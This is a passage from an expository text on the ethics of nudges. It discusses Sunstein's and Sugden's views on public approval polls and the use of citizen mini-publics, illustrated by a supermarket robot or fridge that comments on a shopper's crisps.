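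Sunstein doesn't treat the answers as decisive. People reply quickly and often without the relevant facts, and he thinks it would be easy to word questions to get the answers one wanted. He still thinks officials should take the answers seriously, partly because the people affected may notice something the designers missed.

People may also approve of a nudge without wanting to be nudged themselves. Sugden suggests that they may support it because they think it is good for others, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. The evidence for this is mixed. One study found that approval was the same whether the question described the effects on "people" or on "you", but another found that the wording mattered. Ana could support healthier supermarkets and still not want a refrigerator that comments on her crisps.

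A group that had time to discuss the robot's actual lines would give better evidence than a quick poll. *Individual Autonomy and Public Deliberation in Behavioral Public Policy* recommends public deliberation in mini-publics, small groups of citizens who meet to discuss an issue, partly because autonomy includes reasoning about one's goals as well as how to reach them. Such a group could tell a manufacturer which methods and sponsors people object to once they understand them, but not whether Ana wants to eat fewer crisps.
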